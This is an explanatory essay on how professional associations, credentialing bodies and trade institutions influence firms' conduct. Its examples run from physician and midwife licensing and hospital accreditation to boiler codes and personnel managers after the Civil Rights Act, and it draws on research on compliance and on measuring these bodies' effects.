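# How professional associations, credentialing bodies and trade institutions shape what firms do

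## What professional and trade bodies are, and how they can change a firm's conduct

Professional associations, credentialing bodies and trade institutions are organisations outside any single firm that set standards for the people or companies in one line of work. Some write codes of ethics, while others run examinations, inspect workplaces, or take away a person's right to practise. Doctors, lawyers and accountants have had such bodies for more than a century. People who moderate online platforms or test AI systems for dangerous behaviour have only young or voluntary ones, or none. Much of this work now happens inside companies, so it matters whether a body can change what an employer does, but many have no direct authority over employers.

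A professional association is made up of individuals who share an occupation, such as the American Nurses Association. A trade body is made up of firms from one industry, such as a national association of hotel companies. A credentialing body tests people or firms and issues a licence, certificate or accreditation, as the National Registry of Emergency Medical Technicians (NREMT) does for ambulance staff in the United States. A self-regulatory organisation, which an industry runs or funds, makes rules for its members and can punish them, often under a public regulator. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for American stockbrokers.

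Real bodies often fit more than one of these kinds. The Washington State Bar Association is an association of lawyers that also investigates and prosecutes their misconduct. According to its *2025 Snapshot* (2026), the state's Supreme Court holds exclusive authority over legal practice and delegates many disciplinary functions to the association. More than 20 states place their disciplinary counsel inside the bar, while Colorado and New York keep theirs within the courts, according to the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *After the Complaint*. Licensing boards also combine kinds. The 1,500 or more American boards exercise state power but are staffed mostly by volunteers from the industries they regulate, as the legal scholar Rebecca Haw Allensworth describes in The Practice's *The Fallen Professional* (2026).

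### Licence, certification and accreditation

A licence is permission that a person must have by law to do certain work. Certification is a voluntary attestation that a person, process or product meets a standard. For individuals, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Frequently asked questions about data on certifications and licenses*, distinguishes the two by issuer: a government agency awards a licence, as with teachers and cosmetologists, and a non-governmental body awards a certification, as with project managers. An employer may still require certification when the law does not.

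The public uses "certification" and "licensure" interchangeably, according to NREMT's *Legal Differences Between Certification and Licensure*, and job titles add to the confusion. The National Governors Association warned in *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) that a state may call an occupation "certified" while barring anyone without the credential from the work, which makes the credential a licence. Certified public accountants are a familiar example. An occupation can also move from one category to the other. American nursing organisations began campaigning for certification in 1900, and every state had a certification law by 1923, but the first laws requiring nurses to hold a licence came only in the late 1930s, in New York and California (economist Shirley Svorny, *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation*, 1997).

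Accreditation is formal recognition that an organisation, such as a hospital or a certifier, is competent or meets a standard. When a factory advertises a certificate for ISO 9001, a quality management standard, the certificate comes from a certification body that audited the factory. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote the standard but does not certify anyone. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, may have examined the certification body, but ISO notes that accreditation is optional and that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable.

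The share of workers who hold a licence varies widely by occupation. In 2025, 21.6% of employed Americans had one, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation*. The share was 71.3% among health practitioners, 59.8% in legal occupations and 6.4% in computer and mathematical occupations.

### Three pressures, and how firms respond

Explanations of why firms follow outside norms usually start with *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), in which the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations end up so alike. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, in *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, one of the things that set Powell thinking was seeing brightly dressed students run into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out in sober business clothes. DiMaggio and Powell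 argued that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main cause of bureaucratic sameness, and they named three pressures.

Coercive pressure comes from other organisations on which a firm depends and from the expectations of the surrounding society, according to the original definition, reproduced by CPCRN, an American network of health researchers. A regulator can exert it, as can a customer who buys half of a supplier's output. Mimetic pressure is the pull to copy other organisations, which is strongest when nobody is sure what works. Normative pressure comes from shared training, associations and careers, which push firms towards similar practices. Two safety engineers who took the same courses and read the same journal will tend to propose the same procedure to rival employers, even if neither employer knows what the other has decided.

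DiMaggio and Powell's article proposed hypotheses but didn't test them, and later readers took it to predict more uniformity than it did. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, points out that they never claimed convergence matters more than divergence. Firms can also respond to a body's demands in different ways. In the textbook chapter *How Are Organizations Shaped by Broader Social-Political-Cultural Processes?*, the sociologists Scott and Davis present Christine Oliver's 1991 list of responses, in which a firm can acquiesce, compromise, avoid the demand, defy it, or try to manipulate whoever is making it. A body's influence can also fade. Scott and Davis cite research in which endorsement by medical associations helped hospitals survive while doctors dominated the field, but endorsement by associations of medical administrators helped more once managers and markets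 became dominant.

Avoidance is the response that makes it hardest to judge a professional body. The same school of sociology claimed that organisations "decouple" their formal structure from what they actually do, according to Boxenbaum's *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*. A company can appoint an ethics officer, print a code and carry on as before. This is symbolic compliance, which means adopting the visible signs of compliance without changing conduct. Substantive compliance means making the changes in conduct or outcomes that the norm was meant to bring about. If two firms each open a hotline for reporting fraud, but only one ever investigates a call, a survey that counts hotlines would score them equally.

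### Routes from a body to a firm

Professional bodies change a firm's conduct most directly through hiring. A hospital cannot lawfully staff a ward with unlicensed nurses, so the licensing board controls the pool from which every hospital recruits. Employers can also learn about a board's disciplinary decisions. The National Practitioner Data Bank, which Congress created in 1986, records discipline and malpractice cases, and American hospitals and insurers can consult it. Allensworth describes a Tennessee doctor on probation whose lawyer said "no employer will touch him". But some employers do hire doctors who have been disciplined. One in five doctors in Georgia's public prisons has serious discipline on record, eight times the rate for all physicians in the state. Discipline that stops short of taking the licence therefore changes who works at employers that can be selective, and lowers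 standards at the others.

A body can also shape what staff know and believe before they join a firm. In 2010 the qualification exam for American investment advisers shifted coverage from rules and ethics to technical material. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, compared advisers with the same employer in the same place and year, and found that those who had passed the version with more ethics were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct. They were also more likely to leave employers during a scandal, and such departures predicted future scandals. Comparing colleagues removes differences in company culture, the obvious rival explanation. The two groups may still differ because they qualified under different exams, but the researchers conclude that selection into the qualification does not account for the gap. If the effect holds elsewhere, exams are an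 inexpensive way to improve conduct, since they reach every entrant without anyone having to visit a firm.

Expulsion is the threat people usually have in mind when they ask whether a body can enforce its rules, and its force varies widely. It can end the career of a member who needs a licence to work. A firm expelled from a voluntary trade body may lose only a logo on its website and a seat at the annual conference, unless customers or regulators care who belongs. Peer review, in which practitioners from other firms in the same industry inspect a firm's work, relies less on punishment. The inspectors know the work well enough to notice what an outsider would miss, but they may go easy on a firm whose own staff will be inspecting them next year.

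The last route needs no penalties from the body, because someone else adopts its standard. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, quoted by Scott and Davis, listed "the definitions of negligence and prudence used by the courts" among the forces that shape firms' policies and procedures. If a court treats a profession's guideline as the measure of reasonable care, ignoring it becomes expensive even for a firm that never joined a professional body. Most American health insurers keep a contractual right to drop disciplined doctors from their lists. UKAS reports in *Certification Body Accreditation* that public and private organisations increasingly write accredited certification into contracts, though UKAS sells accreditation and has an interest in the trend. Governments can also adopt a body's standard, as when the US Medicare programme relies on hospital accreditation.

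### What a credential is worth to an employee under pressure

Several of these routes depend on an individual being willing to refuse an order, and Svorny gives an economic reason why a licence might help. Restricted entry and long training raise a professional's later earnings, and the professional loses those earnings if the board revokes the licence. This resembles an "efficiency wage", in which an employer pays more than workers could earn elsewhere so that they have something to lose. Fines are a weaker threat because a wrongdoer can hide assets or go bankrupt. Svorny had in mind doctors who might cheat patients, but the same reasoning applies to an employee whose manager wants a norm broken.

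Let p be the extra chance of losing the credential if the employee obeys, V the value of the credential, and G the cost of refusing, such as a lost promotion or a spell out of work. An employee who looks only at money refuses when

p × V > G

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose the credential brings a premium of $20,000 a year for the 20 years left in a career, and discount future money at 5% a year. Then

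V = 20,000 × (1 − 1.05⁻²⁰) ÷ 0.05 ≈ $249,000

If refusing costs $50,000, then p must exceed 50,000 ÷ 249,000, or about 20%. The threshold rises as retirement approaches. With ten years left, V is about $154,000 and p must exceed 32%. With two years left, V is about $37,000, so even certain loss of the credential would not outweigh the cost of refusing. If there is no revocable credential, V is zero from the start, and the norm depends on conscience, reputation or law.

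A premium of $20,000 is plausible for some occupations. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median weekly earnings of full-time wage and salary workers*, the median worker with a licence earned $1,450 a week in 2025 and the median worker with no credential earned $1,131, a difference of roughly $16,600 over a year. This gap is not adjusted for differences in schooling, age and type of work between the two groups. In computer and mathematical jobs, licensed workers earned less, $1,840 a week compared with $2,027 for those with no credential, so a licence in that field may not carry a premium that a worker could lose.

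A p of 20% is harder to believe. Washington State had 41,375 licensed lawyers in 2025. The Washington State Bar Association opened 2,228 grievances that year, and the system imposed 46 disciplinary actions, including seven disbarments and six resignations in lieu of discipline. Those 13 lost licences equal about 0.6% of the grievances. This percentage differs from p because including unfounded and minor grievances understates the risk after a serious breach, while leaving out breaches that never lead to a grievance overstates it. Still, to believe that p is 20%, the lawyer in the example would have to think a serious breach is over thirty times as likely to end in a lost licence as the average grievance.

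Critics of licensing object to this premium. In a 1958 paper, Reuben Kessel argued that the American Medical Association used its power over the accreditation of medical schools to limit the number of doctors and keep their incomes high. Svorny accepts that restricted entry raises prices but argues that the resulting profit makes discipline effective, and that certification cannot replace licensing because uncertified rivals would compete the profit away. Both sides can be right about the mechanism but differ on whether the honesty it produces is worth the higher prices. According to Svorny, no study had tried to estimate that net gain by 1997. Even without monopoly profits, V need not be zero, since a disbarred lawyer also loses the return on years of training.

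The model omits conscience, which training may strengthen. Andrew Sutherland, who co-wrote the exam study, told MIT Sloan that ethics training can make people value their reputation more and find misconduct psychologically harder. The model also treats the penalty as all or nothing, although most discipline is milder than revocation, and it holds G fixed, although a determined employer can raise it or offer a bonus for going along. Nor does it specify which norms a body enforces. One study of the Antwerp bar in the 1980s, which Svorny cites, found that sanctions fell most often on lawyers' personal failings, such as drunk driving, or on improper behaviour towards the bar association. Finally, the model does not account for whether the firm needs the person who refuses. If the law requires a licensed engineer's signature, a refusal stops the project, but otherwise the manager can give the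 task to someone else.

### Five questions to ask of any body

Five questions bring out most of what separates a body that can move firms from one that cannot.

1. Can firms stay outside? A voluntary scheme has no hold on a firm that never joins.
2. Who inspects? The answer may be the firm itself, its peers, an auditor it pays, or an independent official.
3. Who learns the result? A finding that only the firm sees cannot affect its customers, insurers or recruits.
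4. What is the penalty?
5. Which outside power backs it? This may be a court, a regulator, an insurer or a large buyer.

The table puts the questions to two arrangements described above.

| Question | Lawyers in Washington State | Firms with an ISO management certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Can firms stay outside? | No, if they practise law | Yes, unless a law or a contract demands a certificate |
| Who inspects? | Disciplinary counsel, mostly after a grievance | A certification body, which may or may not hold accreditation |
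| Who learns the result? | The public, for formal discipline; advisory letters stay confidential | Anyone can look up an accredited certificate; a database shows its status |
| What is the penalty? | Admonition, reprimand, suspension or disbarment | Loss of the certificate |
| Which outside power backs it? | The state Supreme Court | Buyers, and in some industries the law |

The bar looks stronger on nearly every row, but it sanctions individual lawyers. The ISO certificate belongs to the organisation, so losing it affects the firm directly.

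### Why effects are hard to measure

Good answers to all five questions still do not prove that a body changes what firms do. The simplest test, comparing members with non-members, is misleading. Well-run firms may join first because joining is easy for them, so members' good conduct may predate their membership. A scheme without real checks may instead attract the firms that comply least, which is known as adverse selection and can bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

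In *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, the management scholar Michael Toffel tried to separate the two effects for ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, using thousands of American manufacturing sites. He found that the standard attracted companies that already performed better and that adopting it led to further improvement. Earlier evaluations of voluntary programmes without independent verification had not found such encouraging results, and Toffel suggests that verification explains the difference. In *The selection and treatment effects of ISO 14001*, Carrillo-Labella, Fort and Saïsset (2026) still describe the causal link between certification and financial performance as unresolved.

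Violation counts are a separate problem, because better inspection finds more violations. In the late 1980s the US workplace safety regulator fined a few large manufacturers millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and reported injuries at similar plants more than doubled, according to the *Daily Herald*. Most likely, the plants had started to write their injuries down. Discipline figures are just as hard to interpret. The State Bar of California's *Annual Discipline Report, Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) records a 17% rise in cases opened, to 21,205, while the number of attorneys disciplined fell from 229 to 154. In the same year the bar lost staff and expanded a programme that settles minor cases without discipline. Neither number shows whether California's lawyers behaved better or worse.

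*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoids both problems. It compares 409 workplaces that California's safety agency picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen, which removes the selection problem. It also uses workers' compensation claims, which do not depend on what an inspector finds. Levine (2012) testified to Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs. This is strong evidence that inspection can change conduct, but the inspectors were government officials with legal powers. It does not show that inspections by a trade body, whose members invite the inspectors in, would have the same effect.

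Professional bodies almost never admit members by lottery, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, and Svorny lists several problems with it. Many studies use exam pass rates to measure how strict a licensing board is, but pass rates also depend on who sits the exam. Rich places may demand both stricter licensing and better-paid professionals, which can make it look as if one caused the other. Quality is hard to observe, and a study that looks only at licence holders can miss harm elsewhere. If licensing makes electricians more expensive and more households do their own wiring, the average licensed job may improve while house fires increase.

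## Medicine, midwifery and boilers: licences and inspection from 1847

American doctors founded the American Medical Association (AMA) in Philadelphia in 1847. They adopted a code of ethics and called for better medical schools, but could not enforce either. A doctor who stayed out of the association could ignore its code, and a school that depended on student fees had good reason to keep admitting whoever could pay. The association's norms became binding only when states passed licensing laws and gave boards the power to enforce them.

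Illinois set the pattern in 1877, when its Medical Practice Act required anyone practising medicine to hold a licence and allowed a new State Board of Health to examine those without a diploma from a recognised school. A year later the board estimated that the law had forced at least 1,400 non-graduates out of the state (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020, *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*). The US Supreme Court upheld medical licensing laws in 1889, in *Dent v. West Virginia*, and by 1900 most states licensed physicians.

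Licensing also gave the profession power over medical schools. The AMA created a Council on Medical Education in 1904, which graded schools and then encouraged the Carnegie Foundation to survey them. The foundation sent Abraham Flexner, an educator with no medical degree, to 155 schools in the United States and Canada. His 1910 report recommended keeping 31 of them. Neither Flexner nor the foundation could close a school, but state boards could make its diploma worthless by rejecting its graduates. In Anderson and colleagues' data for 1900 to 1940, which count each state in each year as one case, boards could reject graduates of "inferior" schools in 96% of cases, while an examination was compulsory in only 32%. So the main barrier to becoming a doctor was the school, and students had little reason to pay for one whose graduates the boards might reject.

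The number of American medical schools fell from 131 in 1910 to 85 in 1920. Flexner gets more credit for this than he deserves, since about 30 schools had already closed in the few years before his report. The closures also did harm, as five of the seven schools that trained Black doctors eventually shut. They also reduced the supply of doctors, which critics such as Kessel accused the AMA of wanting all along.

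### Licensing midwives

Doctors' licensing arrived around the same time as antiseptics, better schools and cleaner water, so its effect on patients is hard to isolate. The effect of licensing is easier to isolate in midwifery. In the early twentieth century most women gave birth at home with one attendant, a doctor or a midwife, so a death in childbirth could be traced to one person's practice. About 700 mothers died for every 100,000 live births. Puerperal fever, an infection of the reproductive tract, caused nearly half of these deaths.

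Doctors blamed midwives for mothers' deaths, although several studies of the time found more deaths among mothers attended by doctors than among those attended by trained midwives. Doctors came to births from patients with infectious diseases, and they used forceps too freely. Some wanted to abolish midwifery altogether. Others thought this impractical and proposed licences instead, which 22 states and at least a dozen municipalities adopted between 1900 and 1940. Requirements varied widely: Mississippi judged applicants on character, cleanliness and intelligence, while California, Washington and Wisconsin required them to graduate from a recognised school and pass an examination.

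Because states acted in different years, Anderson and colleagues could compare the change in maternal deaths in states that had just adopted a law with the change over the same years in states that had not. Their basic equation is

ln(M) = β × L + state effect + year effect + error

where M is maternal deaths per 100,000 live births in a given state and year, and L is 1 if the state required midwives to hold a licence and 0 if it did not. The state effect removes lasting differences between, for example, Mississippi and Vermont. The year effect removes anything that hit the whole country at once, such as the arrival of sulfa drugs in 1937. They estimated β at −0.076, and since e^(−0.076) is about 0.927, licensing went with a fall of about 7.3% in maternal deaths. Adding controls for demography, other health policies, water and milk quality, and each state's own trend moved the estimate very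 little.

Midwives attended about 40% of births before the First World War. If only their patients benefited, deaths among those patients fell by about 18% (7.3 ÷ 40).

The spread of hygiene knowledge seems unlikely to explain the fall in maternal deaths. If that knowledge had reached the licensing states first, other deaths from infection should have fallen there too, but the researchers found no fall in deaths from tetanus or from sepsis unrelated to childbirth. Maternal deaths also did not start to drop before the laws came in. As expected if the laws were responsible, the effect was stronger in cities, where, by many accounts, officials enforced them more strictly, and in states with larger Black populations, where more mothers relied on midwives. Econometricians have since shown that this kind of regression can mislead when laws arrive in different years and their effects grow over time,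 because early adopters serve as the comparison for late ones. The effects did grow here, from about 6–7% in the first two years to 8–11% after five, but that pattern would normally make the method understate the benefit.

Demanding requirements may not have been necessary. In eight of the 18 states with data from before and after the law, a midwife could qualify by taking basic instruction from a public health nurse or a county health officer, and even these laws were associated with a fall of about 5%. Requiring graduation from a midwifery school seemed to help more, but the difference could be due to chance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from simple lessons in cleanliness and when to call a doctor, which midwives had to attend to keep working. The evidence shows that a licence can change how an individual practises, but most of these midwives had no employer to obstruct the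 change.

### The case that licensing mainly restricts supply

Economists have long suspected that licences do more for the people who hold them than for their customers. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger, cited by Anderson and colleagues, estimate that licence holders earn 11% to 18% more than comparable workers without a licence. Professionals stand to lose this premium if they lose their licence, but customers pay for it. Some will go without the service, and others will turn to someone cheaper and worse.

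Several modern studies linked stricter rules for health workers to higher prices but found no improvement in health. In 2000 Kleiner and Robert Kudrle compared the teeth of US Air Force recruits who had grown up under strict and lax rules for dentists. They found no difference in dental health, although strict rules appeared to raise the price of basic dental work. In 2016 Kleiner and other co-authors reported that barring nurse practitioners from prescribing controlled drugs was associated with more expensive check-ups for children but had no relation to infant deaths.

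*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) is a more recent study of licensing, based on home-repair transactions on a large online platform where customers hire tradespeople. The data covered more than a million service requests in 2015, according to JLC's *Research*. Customers paid more attention to a tradesperson's reviews than to whether the platform had verified a licence. Where states had stricter licensing rules, there was less competition and prices were higher, but customers gave no better ratings and were no more likely to use the platform again.

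The usual objection to relying on ratings is that a homeowner can judge punctuality and price but cannot see bad wiring behind a wall, and faulty work may not cause a fire until years after the review. This objection is fair for electricians but weak for painters. Farronato and colleagues also found some evidence that customers treat reviews and licences as substitutes. If so, a licence adds less on a platform with thousands of reviews than it did for a mother in 1910, who had no comparable way to check a midwife's record.

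Anderson and colleagues also reply that most modern studies look at a slight tightening or loosening of rules in an occupation that already has them, whereas the midwifery laws brought requirements to a market that had none. Both sets of findings can hold if the first basic requirement removes the most dangerous practice and later additions mostly raise prices. If so, the midwifery result gives little support for adding another year of training to an existing licence.

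Licensing doesn't always shrink an occupation, either. Census figures suggest that the number of professional midwives rose slightly after the early laws, though the rise could be chance and the census missed many of the untrained women who helped at births. In recent decades some states have introduced licences for midwives who are not nurses, and Kiser (2024), in *Provider Choice, Home Births, and Health Outcomes*, estimates that this increased home births by 20% to 30%. Hall and Horwitz, however, argue in *Midwifery Licensing* that laws against independent practice reduce the supply of midwives and raise the cost of care. Both claims can be true, because licensing laws can give some practitioners a legal way to work that they lacked and bar others who were already working.

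Boards run by the profession can also stretch the definition of their field to keep others out. North Carolina's dental board consisted of six dentists, a hygienist and one consumer (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners*, 2015). It declared teeth whitening to be dentistry and sent cease-and-desist letters to non-dentists who offered it (Troutman, *The State Action Doctrine*). The Federal Trade Commission treated this as a breach of competition law, and the board replied that it was immune as an arm of the state.

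In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the board by six votes to three. It held that a licensing board controlled by active members of the occupation is immune from federal antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. Volunteers from the regulated industries staff most American licensing boards, so the ruling reaches far beyond dentistry. But it does not forbid professionals to sit on boards, and a state can restore the immunity by having officials review a board's decisions. Private associations normally can't claim this immunity because they exercise no state power.

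### From the surgeon to the hospital

A medical licence covers the doctor but not the building, records or nursing, on which the patient's survival may also depend. Surgeons were the first American doctors to address this nationally, founding the American College of Surgeons in 1913 as an association of individuals. Applicants had to submit detailed records of 50 consecutive major operations. The college reports that it rejected 60% of applicants in its first three years because their records were too thin to show whether the surgeons were competent. Surgeons couldn't submit records that their hospitals had never kept, so it made sense to look at the hospitals next.

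The American College of Surgeons began its Hospital Standardization Program in 1917 and sent out inspectors in 1918. The idea came from Ernest Codman, a Boston surgeon who wanted hospitals to follow every patient long enough to learn whether the treatment had worked. In October 1919 the college's director announced that only 89 of 692 hospitals, or 13%, had met the most basic standards. Some of the country's most prestigious hospitals had failed. The college burned the list at midnight in the furnace of the Waldorf Astoria Hotel to keep it from reporters, so patients never learned which hospitals had failed.

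The college's governing board adopted its "Minimum Standard" that December, according to the American College of Surgeons' *The “Minimum Standard” Document*. The one-page standard called for an organised medical staff, accurate records, safe facilities, and suitable diagnostic and treatment services (Jacobs, 2026, *75 Years of Accreditation Reflect a Surgical Legacy*). These requirements concerned what a hospital had or did, whereas Codman had wanted to know what became of its patients.

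About ten years later *Time* magazine reported that 1,919 of 2,761 inspected hospitals, or 70%, were on the approved list. That was a large rise for a programme without legal force, although the earlier figure covered a different group of hospitals. *Time* also reported that deaths had fallen from between 70 and 90 per 1,000 hospital patients to between 20 and 30. The standard may have contributed, but the average stay had also dropped from over 20 days to about 13, and shorter stays mean that fewer deaths occur in hospital.

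In 1951 the college joined the AMA, the American College of Physicians, the American Hospital Association and the Canadian Medical Association to create what is now the Joint Commission, and handed its programme over. Hospitals thus helped found their own inspector through their trade body, the hospital association. Accreditation remained voluntary until 1965, when Congress gave accredited hospitals "deemed status", which meant that the new Medicare and Medicaid programmes would accept accreditation as proof that a hospital was fit to receive federal money. Hospitals could still choose inspection by a state agency. About three-quarters now pay a private accreditor, and the Joint Commission has more than 80% of that market, according to Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*.

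### Two findings about hospital inspection

The Joint Commission inspects US hospitals without warning every 18 to 36 months. The timing of an inspection should not affect who falls ill, so patients admitted that week should resemble those admitted shortly before or after it. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) used this as a natural experiment, comparing 244,787 Medicare admissions during inspection weeks with about 1.46 million in the three weeks on either side, at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012.

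Of patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in other weeks. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or roughly 290 fewer deaths among patients admitted in inspection weeks. In major teaching hospitals the adjusted gap was larger, at 0.38 points.

The drop disappeared soon after the inspectors left. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that the drop had no clear connection with what they were checking, since infections caught in hospital did not fall and most other safety measures did not change. Barnett compared the effect to drivers slowing down when they see a police car. Staff were probably more attentive to everything for a week, though the data cannot show what they did differently.

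Lam and colleagues compared about 4.2 million Medicare admissions in 2014 at 3,337 accredited hospitals and 1,063 that state agencies had inspected instead. For 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% of patients at accredited hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 10.6% at state-inspected hospitals. For six kinds of surgery, the rate was 2.4% in both groups. Accredited hospitals readmitted a slightly smaller share of medical patients and scored slightly worse in patient surveys. The researchers concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality.

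This wording is stronger than the numbers support. The gap for medical patients had a P value of 0.03, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05 but above the stricter limit of 0.0125 that the researchers sensibly set because they were testing four outcomes. The confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points, so the data are compatible with either a trivial or a worthwhile benefit.

The two groups of hospitals were also very different. The American College of Surgeons' *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (2019) points out that the state-inspected group had no major teaching hospitals and only four hospitals with 400 or more beds, while the Joint Commission's group had 216 and 403. Large hospitals take the sickest patients, and the insurance claims used in the study did not record how ill each patient was. Lam and colleagues adjusted for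 size, teaching status and patients' other illnesses, but adjustment can do little where one group has no comparable hospitals. Hospitals with more money may also be more likely to seek accreditation and would do better anyway, which could bias the results in accreditation's favour. The college, which helped to create the Joint Commission, credits accreditation in the same column with 12,000 fewer deaths. That figure is right only if accreditation caused the whole 0.4-point gap, which the study can't establish.

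The two studies seem to conflict because they compare different things. Barnett and colleagues compared a hospital under observation with the same hospital a few weeks earlier or later. Lam and colleagues compared hospitals under two systems of inspection, so any benefit that both systems bring would cancel out. The short-lived effect is also far too small to show up in yearly figures. Spread over the 78 to 156 weeks between visits, a one-week drop of 0.12 points lowers average mortality by 0.0008 to 0.0015 points, while Lam and colleagues' confidence interval is 0.7 points wide. Their result therefore doesn't rule out that inspectors save lives every time they visit. If mortality drops because staff pay more attention when watched, more frequent visits might help more than a longer list of standards, unless staff get used to being watched.

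Research from other countries is divided. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (2021), a systematic review, counted 15 studies with positive effects on patients' outcomes, five without, and none with an overall negative effect. However, the studies linking accreditation to lower mortality came from only two schemes, the Joint Commission's and Denmark's. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (2024) found no significant improvement after accreditation and a possible rise in deaths. The researchers considered whether accredited hospitals had begun to receive sicker patients, but this explanation is less convincing because deaths from heart attacks rose as well. Kayfes (2026), in *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, compared 1,043 large American hospitals under two rival accreditors. The comparison may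 help a hospital choose between them, but it can't show what accreditation itself adds because it had no unaccredited group.

### Boilers, insurers and the engineers' code

Engineers influenced firms differently, through the machines that firms bought. In the 1850s a steam boiler exploded in the United States almost every four days, and in 1865 an explosion on the Mississippi steamer *Sultana* killed more than 1,800 people. Many factory owners assumed that a boiler would occasionally explode and kill a worker or two, according to the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler, which grew out of a club whose members rejected that assumption.

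British engineers had already organised boiler inspections. *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* recounts that the Manchester Steam Users' Association at first offered no insurance against explosions, and that in 1859 a new company became the first to insure the boilers it inspected. Hartford Steam Boiler brought this arrangement to the United States in 1866. According to the company's own *The history of HSB*, its "Hartford Standards" soon became the specifications for building and maintaining boilers.

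The insurer had a strong reason to inspect boilers properly because it paid when one failed. It could also refuse to cover an owner who ignored its advice, much as insurers later put pressure on nuclear power stations. The Joint Commission has less reason to inspect properly, because it collects a fee from the hospital it inspects and does not pay when a patient dies.

It is harder to say how well insurers' inspection worked. In 1869 the Hartford company reported that only one of the 2,500 boilers in its care had been damaged that month, and only slightly, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. This figure proves little. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* reports that the country had some 100,000 boilers by 1890 and that more than 2,000 had exploded over roughly the previous decade, which suggests a rate of at least 0.2% a year. At that rate, 2,500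 ordinary boilers would have had about five explosions a year, so most months would have passed without one. An insurer can also improve its record by turning away the worst boilers, which does not make those boilers any safer.

Owners could avoid inspection by going without insurance, even as typical boiler pressure rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890. In March 1905 an old backup boiler exploded at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and shot up through three floors and the roof. The collapse and fire killed 58 people and injured 117. Massachusetts responded by creating a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published the state's boiler laws in 1908, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*.

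If every state had written its own rules, manufacturers would have had to build a different boiler for each. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional association founded in 1880, began work on a common code in 1911. According to ASME, the volunteers who wrote it included boiler makers and users. The first edition, published in 1915, ran to 114 pages.

ASME could not make anyone use the code, but states wrote it into their laws, and most now require new boilers to meet it. Many also accept inspections by insurance company staff who hold a state commission, so insurers kept the inspection role they had in the 1860s. In states that adopted the code, manufacturers had to follow it whether or not the factory owners who bought their boilers belonged to ASME or agreed with it.

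The arrangement also suited most of the parties. Manufacturers gained a national market, insurers got a standard to inspect against, and states no longer had to write technical rules themselves. Hospital standards are harder to enforce by inspection than rules on the thickness of a boiler's steel plates, because ward staff may be attentive only while the inspector is there.

ASME credits the code with a significant contribution to public safety. This is probably right, but the evidence is much weaker than for midwives, because ASME's history gives only the sequence of events. Over the same decades steel improved and electric motors replaced steam engines in many factories, so explosions would have become rarer even without the code. States adopted the code at different times, so they could be compared in the way Anderson and colleagues compared them for maternal deaths.

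## Personnel managers and lawyers inside firms since 1964

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned American employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but it did not define discrimination or explain how an employer could show that it had stopped discriminating. Personnel managers, their associations and lawyers responded by developing grievance procedures, equal-opportunity offices and written rules for promotion. Personnel managers were not licensed as doctors are, and their associations had no right to inspect anyone, so their influence came from seeming to know what a court would want.

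The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the best-known theory of this process. In her account, a vague law leaves employers unsure how to comply, and professionals recommend remedies, often modelled on court procedures. As more employers adopt these remedies, they come to look like ordinary good management, and judges begin to accept them as evidence that an employer has obeyed the law. Edelman called this process "legal endogeneity" because the organisations a law regulates help to decide what it means. Edelman (2016) sets out the full argument in *Working Law*. If she is right, a profession can reshape the law without formal authority over firms or judges, but the result may protect employers better than it protects their staff.

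### A law without instructions

Most employers did not worry at first, because Title VII covered only those with 100 or more employees and federal enforcement was weak. In 1965 President Johnson ordered federal contractors to take "affirmative action" against inequality, but did not define the term. Dobbin and Sutton (1998), in *The Strength of a Weak State*, describe how employers' legal risk then grew without the rules becoming clearer. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) the Supreme Court ruled against job tests that disproportionately excluded one group, even if the employer had not meant to discriminate. In 1972 Congress allowed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces Title VII, to sue employers. Title VII suits rose from several hundred a year in the early 1970s to more than 5,000 a year by the end of the decade.

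American employers that wanted to obey the general ban on discrimination still had to guess how. Judges disagreed about hiring quotas and employment tests, and higher courts often reversed them. One publisher issued its equal-opportunity manual as a serial because the law kept changing. Managers therefore needed experts to tell them what the ban required. In France, by contrast, the law told employers to set aside 3% of jobs for disabled workers, so a manager could check compliance by counting.

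According to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024), Edelman's 1992 article named three features of a law that leave organisations to work out its meaning: ambiguity, a focus on procedures, and weak enforcement. Even when enforcement is weak, a firm that fears an occasional expensive lawsuit and does not know what would prevent one has reason to buy something that looks like protection.

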